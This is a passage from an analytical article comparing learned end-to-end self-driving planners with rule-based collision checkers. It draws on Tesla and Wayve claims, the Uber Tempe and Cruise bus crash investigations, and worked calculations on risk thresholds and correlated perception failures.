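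The example is therefore a better argument for a learned planner than for removing the checker beneath it. A checker that tests only for collisions would allow the detour because the road is clear. But the checker in *Seeing Is Not Steering* also rejects any trajectory in an oncoming lane, so it would force the car to drive through the water or wait. Elluswamy's objection does apply to tests like that one, which replace a judgement about risk with a crude ban.

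A model trained to copy human drivers also copies their faults, such as speeding, following too closely and rolling through stop signs. Recordings alone are not enough for the model to separate habits that reflect good values from those that reflect bad ones. Tesla says it selects high-quality driving to learn from, but whoever sets the selection criteria is making a judgement about values.

### What a list of objects leaves out

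Elluswamy's second argument is that what perception passes to planning can leave out information the planner needs. In one of his scenes, some chickens want to cross the road, while in another, some geese have no intention of moving. A perception module that reports each animal's type, position and speed might give the planner nearly identical lists for both. Engineers could add a field for "wants to cross", but the next scene would need another field, and the set of fields would never be complete.

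An end-to-end network has no such list. During training, the software works out how much each parameter contributed to an error in steering or braking and adjusts it, including the parameters that process the camera images. If a lowered head or a step towards the kerb helps to predict what a good driver would do, the network can learn to detect it, even if no engineer has thought of it.

A safe-distance rule has a similar limitation because it uses only a few measured quantities. In a Tesla video that Elluswamy describes, the road is wet and a car ahead begins to slide. FSD brakes well before it's obvious that a collision could follow. Elluswamy says the model has to predict that the car may hit the barrier and bounce back into the Tesla's path. A rule that compares the current gap with a minimum safe distance would not react while the gap was still above that minimum.

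Braking early shortens the distance a car needs for a hard stop later. A car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 52 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². If it first slows gently at 3 m/s² for two seconds, its speed falls to 19 m/s and it then needs only 30 m. This could prevent a crash, and an override that acts only at the last moment can't provide it.

One video chosen by the company can't show how reliably the model does this. The model also may not have anticipated a bounce off the barrier. It would have braked at the same moment if it had only learned to slow down whenever a car moves oddly on a wet road. That simpler skill would still be useful, but it might not carry over to a dry road.

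Elluswamy acknowledges that learning to drive from data is difficult. He estimates that 30 seconds of video and other data amount to about 2 billion pieces of input, which the network has to reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration. With so much input, the network can easily learn a false connection. For instance, drivers in the recordings may often brake for a pedestrian just after the car ahead has braked. The network could learn to respond to the brake lights and then fail to brake for a pedestrian when there is no car ahead.

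Tesla's answer is to collect more data. Elluswamy says its fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, from which software picks out the most useful parts. That is about 4.4 million hours, so a danger that arises once in a million hours would occur about four times a day across the fleet. Engineers couldn't think up examples at that rate. But the model may not learn from them quickly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a tenth-root relationship between data and error in *Driving The Long Tail*, under which ten times as much data would cut the error rate by only about a fifth.

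### Caution in unfamiliar situations

Wayve's argument concerns situations for which nobody has written a suitable rule. Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens. He said people stay safe because they become more careful when they don't know what is coming next.

A careful driver who sees a mattress flapping on the roof of the car ahead drops back without working out when it will come loose or where it will land. A written rule works only if the danger is defined as a testable condition, such as an object in the lane or a gap below the minimum, and neither condition is met until the mattress falls.

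Alex Kendall, Wayve's co-founder and chief executive, described an example in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. On a drive that day, the car came to a pedestrian crossing where a road worker was rolling out something like a carpet but didn't want to step out. The car had to work out whether it could pass without giving way. A rule to always stop for people at crossings might have kept it there until the worker left.

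To prepare its system for scenes like this, Wayve trains world models, networks that generate what the car's cameras and other sensors would record next. Kendall says these models recombine real data in new ways but don't replace it. He credits them with some of the car's cautious habits, such as edging forward at a turn with a blocked view until it can see, and slowing in London fog to suit the visibility. Koopman wanted this kind of caution from the robotaxi outside the Santa Monica school.

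Kendall also says that Wayve's measures of safety are almost the same in every country where it drives, whereas its model needs new training for road signs and local driving customs. When the company moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of its best performance. If the safety claim holds up, it supports the idea that a model can learn collision avoidance in one place and use it in another. But Kendall gave no numbers for safety, and it isn't clear how Wayve measures it.

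In the Fail2Drive experiment, by contrast, the learned model was the brittle part. Without a guard, TransFuser v6 did much worse when hazards took an unfamiliar form, and those were the routes where Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' written guard helped. Wayve trains its system on far more varied data than a research model gets, so it might do better, but the company would have to publish comparable results to show that.

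The two findings are compatible if "brittle" covers two kinds of rule. A rule for a specific situation, such as passing a double-parked van, fails when the situation changes a little. A rule against driving into anything solid doesn't depend on a list of situations. Badrinarayanan's criticism is therefore much stronger against the first kind of rule than the second.

### How a model learns to avoid crashes it has rarely seen

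Imitation alone is a weak way to learn collision avoidance, because recordings of good drivers contain few near-crashes and small errors compound.

Suppose a model places the car 5 cm too far to the right, and the recordings contain so few examples of correcting this that the error grows by half each second. After eight seconds the car is about 1.3 m out of position and probably leaving its lane. At every moment the model's output may have been close to what a human driver would have done from the correct position, but the car was no longer there.

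The problem is as old as learned driving. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), which describes work at the autonomous driving company Nuro, traces imitation learning back more than 35 years to ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer from recorded driving.

One remedy is to create the missing mistakes artificially. To train ChauffeurNet, a 2018 model, Waymo's engineers took recordings of normal driving, shifted the car out of position, and constructed a smooth path back for the model to copy. Some of these synthetic perturbations put the car on course for a collision or the edge of the road, so the engineers could also penalise those outcomes in training. SafetyNet later used similar perturbations. The method teaches recovery without recordings of real mistakes, but only from the kinds of mistake that engineers decide to create.

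"Imitation Is Not Enough", a 2022 paper by Waymo researchers, adds reinforcement learning to imitation learning. The model still learns normal driving from human recordings, but it also drives in simulation, where it loses reward for crashing. It therefore learns from its own mistakes, including ones that no engineer thought to create.

Booher and colleagues combined the two methods differently. Imitation-based models propose several trajectories, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. The choice depends on two learned estimates for each trajectory: how well it serves progress and other goals, and how risky it is. The software first discards every trajectory whose estimated risk is above a set threshold.

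Suppose a car is waiting at a junction and the risk threshold is 0.05. Waiting has a progress score of 1 and an estimated risk of 0.001. Creeping forward scores 4 with a risk of 0.01, and driving straight across scores 10 with a risk of 0.2. The software discards the last option because its risk exceeds the threshold, and will usually creep forward. If every option exceeded the threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce risk, would take over. The system keeps separate risk estimates for other road users, road edges and the car's physical limits, and rejects a trajectory if any of them is too high.

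In Nuro's own simulation tests, this produced far fewer collisions than the imitation model alone, although the car left the road slightly more often. Nuro also tested it on public roads, where it crept forward at a crossing where the other traffic didn't have to stop. The design resembles a checker with a fallback, but the risk estimate is learned, so the threshold protects the car only when that estimate is right.

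Some newer systems, such as DriveSafer, train with penalties and also replace bad trajectories, so their results don't show how much the training contributed.

Tesla's training has also moved beyond imitation. Its September 2026 release notes, listed in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), mention an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. Notebookcheck lists hazards that Tesla uses in training, including a child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, a door opening during an overtake, and a dropped traffic cone. If engineers choose the hazards and the rewards, avoidance emerges only partly from copying good drivers. This makes Tesla's claim less surprising and the cars probably safer.

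It also brings back the need for foresight, since someone has to think of a hazard to put it on the list. In Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, four former employees said that staff worked long hours training the software on specific hazards and mapping routes before public demonstrations, and that this work could not be repeated on a broad scale. Workers who reviewed video from customers' cars also described crashes with animals and other accidents in which the car sometimes didn't brake before impact. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The clips can't show how often this happens, because staff review them partly to find failures.

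A learned simulator can produce more hazards than people can list. Elluswamy says Tesla has trained one that creates camera images in response to the car's actions and can make another vehicle suddenly cut in. But Tesla trained the simulator on the same data as the driving model. If the recordings contain hardly any motorcyclists lying in the road, the simulator may depict them badly, and a driving model that passes tests in the simulator may fail on the street. Elluswamy calls evaluation the hardest of the challenges he describes.

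### Penalties, limits and thresholds

Training with rewards and penalties makes collision avoidance a matter of degree. Tesla describes FSD's choice of trajectory as a continuous probabilistic optimisation, and gives this as one reason FSD doesn't fit rule-based regulations. A hard constraint can't remove risk either, although it sounds safer.

Consider a manoeuvre that saves time and is worth 5 units to the policy. It carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, and the penalty for a collision is 1,000,000 units. The expected cost is

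0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 unit

The benefit exceeds the expected harm by 4 units, so the policy performs the manoeuvre. It would do so at any collision risk up to five in a million. A large fleet that performed the manoeuvre 10 million times a year would average ten collisions a year, even though each decision was correct by the policy's own measure.

Raising the penalty a hundredfold raises the expected penalty to 100 units, so the policy rejects the manoeuvre. But it would then also reject any other manoeuvre worth 5 units unless the risk was below one in 20 million. Passing a cyclist might never meet that threshold, in which case the car would stay behind the cyclist for miles.

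Every journey carries some risk, so a constraint that allowed none would forbid all driving. A usable constraint therefore needs a threshold too. The table compares the original penalty with a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for each manoeuvre.

| Benefit | Collision risk | Expected cost | With the penalty | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Taken | Allowed |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Refused | Allowed |
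| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Refused | Forbidden |
| 50 | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | Taken | Forbidden |

The limit is needed because, with only a penalty, a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of risk (bottom row). For example, a dangerous overtake could become worthwhile if a passenger is in a hurry. The penalty is still needed because a limit alone allows pointless risks as long as they are small (second row).

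People still have to choose the limit, and it's easy to set badly. A trip with 100 manoeuvres, each at a limit of 1 in 100,000, would carry a collision risk of about 1 in 1,000, even though the limit sounds strict. A planner that checks each manoeuvre separately can stay within the limit every time and still drive dangerously over a week.

Both methods also depend on the estimate of risk. If a model puts the manoeuvre's risk at one in a million when the true figure is one in a thousand, the policy is given a penalty of 1 unit instead of 1,000, and the limit also allows the manoeuvre. RSS doesn't estimate probabilities, but its braking limits are thresholds of the same kind, because whoever sets them decides which risks to ignore.

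### The safeguards that remain

Kendall is sceptical of combining learned driving with hard-coded limits. He told Sequoia Capital that some people now accept end-to-end AI but want it "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees", and that such hybrids often combine the weaknesses of both approaches or just add cost and complexity. The results with newer planners partly support his view, since several filters reduced collisions but left the car stuck.

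He said Wayve's system has to be "safe by design" because developers can't simply add data and hope that hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that learns from data throughout and still supports a safety case. For cars that drive without supervision, he also favours using radar and lidar alongside cameras, because radar and lidar provide redundancy and can detect things that cameras can't.

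Shirouzu reports that Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the traffic as it develops and identifies safe paths for the vehicle, but it is unclear whether this map is independent of the driving network. The map could work as a checker if a separate system compared each trajectory with it. If it is instead another output of the driving network, any hazard the network missed would also be missing from the map. Kendall did not mention any written rule, independent checker or fallback that Wayve keeps. Cars from its manufacturing partners will probably have ordinary AEB, but he didn't discuss how that would work with Wayve's software.

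Nissan plans to use Wayve's system in a people carrier in Japan, but its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that it's "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Kendall thinks it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to have a single line of code that explains each action, and says that tools for understanding these networks have improved. Elluswamy says that Tesla's model can output a 3D reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. These help engineers find faults, but the network that makes the mistake also produces the explanation, so the explanation doesn't give the car a second chance to avoid a crash.

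Siddartha Khastgir, who researches safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end models should be quicker to develop and deploy, but that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

Tesla's cars still have AEB as a last-moment safeguard. According to the *Collision Avoidance Assist* page of Tesla's Model S manual, AEB turns on every time the driver starts the car, though the driver can switch it off for the current drive. It almost certainly stays active under FSD, because Tesla recorded more than 67,000 AEB activations in North America during FSD driving in the first ten months of 2025. Tesla's most widely used learned driver is therefore backed up by both a person and AEB.

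Tesla's automatic emergency braking (AEB) is much weaker than the checkers beneath other learned planners. Tesla describes it as braking when a collision seems unavoidable, to make the impact less severe, and warns that it is "not designed to avoid a collision". It doesn't check the planned trajectory several seconds ahead. It also stops braking when the driver turns the wheel sharply or accelerates hard, and the manual page doesn't explain whether FSD's learned planner can cancel the braking in the same way.

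It remains unconfirmed whether Tesla's robotaxis have a separate braking function that can override the driving software, and the question matters more here because many of the cars run without a safety monitor. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla has removed the monitors in most places outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles by early September. The first robotaxis were Model Ys, and Tesla says that active safety features, including AEB, are standard on all its cars built since September 2014 and protect people "at all times". This suggests that the robotaxis have AEB, but not that it can override their software. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) covers what happens after a crash, when the car should stop, park, disable its autonomous mode and contact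 Tesla.

In September 2026 Tesla also began using FSD, its learned driving system, to protect people who are driving manually. A feature called Automatic Collision Evasion can switch FSD on if a frontal collision is imminent and braking may not be enough (Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026)). FSD can then steer, brake or accelerate to avoid the hazard. It can also take over when the driver seems inattentive or has apparently switched FSD off by accident.

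At high speed, a car can avoid an obstacle in less distance by steering than by braking. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves 2 m to the side in 0.9 seconds, or about 27 m of road. At 10 m/s, braking and swerving take about the same distance. But a car that swerves needs somewhere safe to go, and choosing where requires judging the lanes, the verge and everyone nearby. A learned model may well do this better than a short list of rules.

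The feature still operates under fixed conditions. Teslarati reports that, for frontal collisions, Tesla limits it to highways at speeds below 85 mph, with no pedestrians or cyclists detected and no slippery surface. Those limits are a sensible precaution. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* warns that steering in response to a false alarm is more dangerous than braking, and notes that Tesla hasn't explained how the software determines that steering is safer.

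### Tesla's emergency-braking figures

Tesla offers the AEB records as evidence that its model has learned to avoid dangerous situations. Each activation means the car detected an imminent collision, so fewer activations should mean fewer close calls. Tesla found that from January to October 2025, FSD had 74 to 84% fewer activations per mile in North America than manual driving in Teslas with the same active safety features.

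| Type of road | Manual driving, activations per million miles | FSD, activations per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 118.6 | 30.9 | 74% |
| Arterial | 176.0 | 34.4 | 80% |
| Urban collector | 231.2 | 44.1 | 81% |
| Local access | 343.8 | 55.9 | 84% |

The comparison covers about 1.9 billion FSD miles, too many for chance to explain the difference. Comparing each type of road separately also matters, because drivers use FSD more on highways, where activations are rarer with or without it.

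But Tesla states that it couldn't control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting or scene complexity. Drivers choose when to use FSD, and may avoid it when conditions look difficult. Suppose that on one type of road AEB activates 50 times per million miles in easy conditions and 400 times in hard ones, whoever is driving. If 95% of FSD miles are in easy conditions, the FSD rate is 67.5. If manual miles are split evenly, the manual rate is 225. FSD would show a 70% reduction without being any better at avoiding danger. The real difference in conditions is probably smaller, but nobody outside Tesla can work out how much of the result comes from that difference.

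As with any Level 2 record, the figure also reflects the driver's actions. If the driver corrects FSD in time, AEB may never activate, in which case the model's mistake is not counted. Tesla's own account attributes the system's overall safety partly to driver monitoring and the driver's ability to intervene. The same document reports lower collision rates for FSD, which have the same limitation.

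A third weakness is that AEB activations are used to measure FSD's safety, even though both systems rely on the same vehicle's cameras. If glare hides a pedestrian from both, AEB doesn't activate, and the drive counts as free of close calls. A lower activation rate is good evidence that the planner gets into fewer dangerous situations that the car can detect, but it doesn't measure the ones the car misses.

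Tesla's European figures are less clear. Tesla's own test drivers used FSD there with as little human input as possible, so their corrections should have hidden fewer of its mistakes. On highways and arterial roads, activations were more than 90% lower than in customers' manual driving. They were 70% lower on urban collectors, although Tesla reports a range of 77 to 97% for all three road types in its summary. On local roads, they were 4.5% higher. That figure is based on only 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, across several versions of the software, so it doesn't show that FSD is worse there. But local roads are where people step out between parked cars, and where the American figures showed the largest improvement.

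## Whether the rule sees the object in time

A collision rule works from the perception system's description of the road. Its guarantee doesn't cover an object that the system misses, or whose position or future movement it gets wrong, so the car can crash even when the rule's arithmetic is correct.

With the first set of values in the RSS example, two cars travelling at 20 m/s need a gap of 56.5 m. If the car ahead is 52 m away and perception puts it at 57 m, this small error makes the gap pass the check even though it is too short for the worst case.

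This is a serious objection to relying on a fixed rule, but it doesn't by itself favour a learned policy, which depends on the same sensors. The two designs should be compared on how they behave when perception goes wrong, and two well-documented crashes help with that comparison.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software and sensors, including lidar, radar and cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated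 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
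| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, which left it with only her current position. Suppose she was walking at 1.4 m/s. Two readings half a second apart would show that she had moved 0.7 m towards the car's lane, and a simple projection would put her in front of the car.

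The software used assumptions about each class of object in place of the missing information. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no destination to unknown objects, so it predicted that they would stay still. It didn't include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

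At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected the pedestrian as an object partly in the car's lane. It assumed the object would not move and planned to steer around it. Three-tenths of a second later, she was further across the lane and that plan no longer worked. The software identified an emergency only at that point.

Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, a feature called action suppression. During that second, the software could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over, though the software did not alert her that the second had begun. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

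If the hazard was still there after a second and the car could avoid a collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't avoid one, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The operator spent about five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before impact, started to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four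 seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

### What perception got wrong and what the rule got wrong

Uber's sensors detected the woman early enough. She was about 107 m away when the radar picked her up, and a car braking at 7 m/s² from 44 mph needs 28 m to stop. The software went wrong in the next steps, when it classified her, tracked her and predicted her path.

A better collision rule could have done little about those mistakes. RSS, for example, needs each object's sideways speed, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the history that would have shown how she was moving. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it responded to each change by assuming she was static, and a proof about a static object doesn't apply to a woman walking into the road. With a correct prediction, the car wouldn't have needed an emergency rule. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds,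 it was about 48 m from her 2.5 seconds before impact and could have stopped by braking at a little over 4 m/s².

The rule failed separately, in the last 1.2 seconds. By then the prediction was right and the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian, but the software waited a second before braking, a delay called action suppression. Without the delay, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if she had been in the same place, because under a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The slow build-up of braking was therefore about as harmful as the action suppression that most accounts of the crash focus on.

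The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have saved her, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking started 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The braking worked largely because the slower car arrived later, which gave her time to walk clear. Braking at once can therefore help even when the car can't stop in time.

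Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. This favours the system, because its weakness would be detecting her in the dark. The car was travelling at about the top speed for which Volvo designed the pedestrian function, 43 mph. But the result is supported by a physical test in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

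Uber changed both perception and the rule. Its software now kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when that could only reduce the impact. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and didn't hit her. Uber ran this test itself on software it had revised after the crash, so the result doesn't show how the software would handle a different unexpected situation. But the car braked so early that the emergency rule was hardly needed, which suggests that it avoided the crash mainly because of the perception changes.

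Both sides of the argument over learned driving can cite this crash. It supports Elluswamy's complaint about lists of objects, because the woman's movement was in the sensor data and the software discarded it before planning. An end-to-end network wouldn't have failed in quite that way. However, the NTSB could trace the failure to one design decision, and Uber could correct it, which would be much harder with a large network. The Volvo tests are also good evidence for having a separate braking system that doesn't share the main software's mistakes.

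### The bus that Cruise's car hit

The other crash was much less serious. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco, even though its software had detected the bus correctly. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and the bus then slowed down. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

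An invented example shows how little time such a mistake leaves. A car is 10 m behind a bus, and both are travelling at 8 m/s. The bus brakes gently, at 2 m/s². If the car starts braking at 6 m/s² within two and a half seconds, it stops safely behind the bus. If the software keeps estimating the bus's speed at 8 m/s for three seconds, the gap shrinks to 1 m before the car brakes, and the car hits the bus at a relative speed of about 5 m/s.

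Cruise traced the fault to software it had released on 12 January and installed a correction two days after the crash. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and Cruise reported no other collision from the same cause. This explanation comes from Cruise itself, but it is specific, and the company had little to gain from admitting that its car had detected the bus and misjudged it.

An article in The Robot Report, a trade publication, says that the software misclassified the bus as an ordinary, shorter one, which conflicts with the recall filing. It also proposes a much simpler rule. If a car detects any mass ahead that it would hit at its present speed, it must brake hard, however the software classifies the mass.

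That rule would probably have prevented the bus crash. The rear section was directly ahead, and the distance to it was shrinking. A checker using its own measurements could have detected this without knowing that the bus had two parts. A checker that took its predictions from the main software would have approved the trajectory, because those predictions showed the bus moving away.

In Tempe the simple rule would have helped less. The woman was not directly ahead of the car until about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 27 m to stop, even if the brakes had worked instantly. It might have just missed her or hit her at low speed. To brake earlier, the software would have had to predict that she would keep walking.

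Uber's software discarded a person's past movements whenever it reclassified her. Cruise's software relied for too long on an assumption about something it could no longer see. Storing more history, or less, wouldn't fix both problems. A car has to keep track of a child who has just walked behind a van, but its estimate of what is hidden shouldn't outweigh a direct measurement of what is in front of it.

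Even a rule that reacts to predictions can put the car in danger if the prediction is uncertain. In an earlier recall filing, Cruise describes a car that stopped because it predicted that a speeding vehicle in a right-turn lane would turn right. Cruise presents stopping as the lesser of two risks, but whether it was depends on where the other driver was actually going.

### When two systems miss the same hazard

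The usual remedy for missed hazards is a second perception system, such as the one Zoox says its collision checker has. If each system misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 1,000,000.

As with a planner and its checker, the pair misses far more hazards if some misses have a common cause. Suppose a tenth of each system's misses happen in conditions that make both fail, such as thick spray. Of the 10,000 hazards that one system misses, the other now also misses 1,000. The pair then misses about 1 hazard in 10,000, a hundred times more than the first calculation suggested.

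If each system misses a fraction p of hazards, and a share s of those misses has a common cause, the fraction that both miss is

s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The first term covers the shared misses and the second the coincidences. With p at 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Hazards that both systems miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
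| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

The first term soon dominates. If a tenth of misses are shared, making both systems ten times better improves the pair only tenfold, to about 1 in 100,000. If the misses were independent, the same work would improve it a hundredfold. Cutting the shared misses from 10% to 1% would help almost as much as making both systems ten times better, and may be easier.

A car can have several kinds of sensor but only one perception system. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the usual design, in which software combines camera, radar and lidar data into one picture of the road. The sensors overlap but are not independent, the paper points out, because the software relies on all of them working. Mud on the front camera could spoil the whole picture. The alternative is to build two complete pictures, for example one from cameras and one from radar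 and lidar, each good enough to drive by. Uber's test car combined data from three types of sensor into one classification for each object, so there was no second classification to contradict it.

Using different types of sensor helps. Waymo says that radar can detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view, while lidar measures shapes precisely. But several problems can defeat more than one type of sensor at once.

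Occlusion is the simplest of these problems. A child behind a parked SUV is hidden from every camera and lidar on the car because they all have nearly the same viewpoint, so a second perception system would not detect the child any sooner.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that the software behind both radar and lidar sometimes has trouble telling a stationary object from the background, which makes it more likely that both will miss it. The paper concludes that using sensors with different physical principles reduces common causes of failure but can't eliminate them. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds, although such crashes can also have causes other than missed detection.

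*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five groups: hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Temperature changes can shift the calibration of lidar and radar. Sensors can also fall out of sync, so that the software combines views from slightly different moments. In a car travelling at 20 m/s, a mismatch of a tenth of a second misplaces a stationary object by 2 m, even if every sensor is working.

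Combining sensors can also hide a fault. Possenti and colleagues note that software that gives less weight to poor data can keep working without identifying which sensor is failing, or why. The car may then drive normally without one of its safeguards.

Training data is a less visible common cause of failure. If two networks learn from recordings that contain almost no people lying in the road, both may overlook such a person, even if one uses camera images and the other lidar. Using separate computers and programming teams would not prevent this.

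### What researchers have measured

Few studies measure how often two perception systems fail together, and the clearest figures come from much simpler tasks than driving. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained neural networks to recognise small images, such as handwritten characters and everyday objects. They varied the networks' training data, design and starting values, then checked whether different networks made mistakes on the same images. Even the most different networks had an error correlation of nearly 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide.

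For two systems with the same low miss rate, the correlation is almost equal to the share of misses with a common cause. A correlation of 0.60 therefore corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where adding a second system reduces misses only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,700.

That number doesn't apply directly to cars, because some images are ambiguous for any observer, which raises the correlation, and a modern driving system makes mistakes under quite different conditions. But the experiment does undermine the assumption that two networks are independent if different people trained them on different data.

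Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks with an added penalty for making the same mistakes. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. They also gave each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more efficiently, though not enough for the networks to perform like independent systems. Using different sensors is therefore better than using different networks, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two miss rates.

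Research on real driving data supports the same conclusion. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares three camera-based and three lidar-based detectors. The camera-based detectors had similar weaknesses, and all were worse at finding pedestrians who were far away or looked small. The lidar-based detectors' performance depended less on distance and more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes, and they found moving pedestrians more reliably. A second camera network would often miss the same distant pedestrian as the first, while a lidar network might find her, particularly if she was walking.

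Overlap between sensors also depends on distance. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines recorded city driving and finds that camera and lidar detections overlap most for objects very close to the car. The paper treats this mainly as a way to save computing, since software can discard some of the nearby lidar data. It is a drawback for safety, because a fast car most needs both sensors to detect objects that are farther away, where they overlap less. At 30 m/s, the car in the first stopping-distance example needs 90 m to stop.

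A miss rate for each sensor, averaged over all objects, can't show any of this. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead compares the camera's and the lidar's results for each object and looks for features that explain why they disagree. Disagreement is useful to a car because it marks cases where one sensor can correct the other. But it doesn't reveal hazards that both sensors missed. To find those, engineers have to compare the sensors' results with a reliable record of what was on the road.

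Possenti and colleagues have published a tool that could help with deliberate tests. It adds 94 kinds of simulated fault, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. A developer could add the same fault to the inputs of a planner and its checker and count how often both fail, which would measure common causes of failure. So far the paper only illustrates what the faults look like in the data.

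Independence also reduces the amount of testing needed. A developer would have to test a pair of systems on about 3 million hazards without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the pair misses no more than 1 in 1,000,000. If the systems are independent, the developer only has to show that each misses no more than 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 hazards per system by the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, again without a miss.

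The saving is large, but it depends entirely on the two systems missing hazards independently. Suppose each system misses 1 hazard in 10,000, and both always miss the same ones. A developer who tested each system on a separate set of 3,700 hazards would have about an even chance of passing both tests, yet the pair would miss hazards a hundred times as often as claimed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts separate tests only if the developer has analysed whether the systems are independent, or has included their dependence in the calculation. That analysis has to cover sensors, weather, software and training data, because the test results alone can't show whether the systems are independent.

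### Deliberate interference

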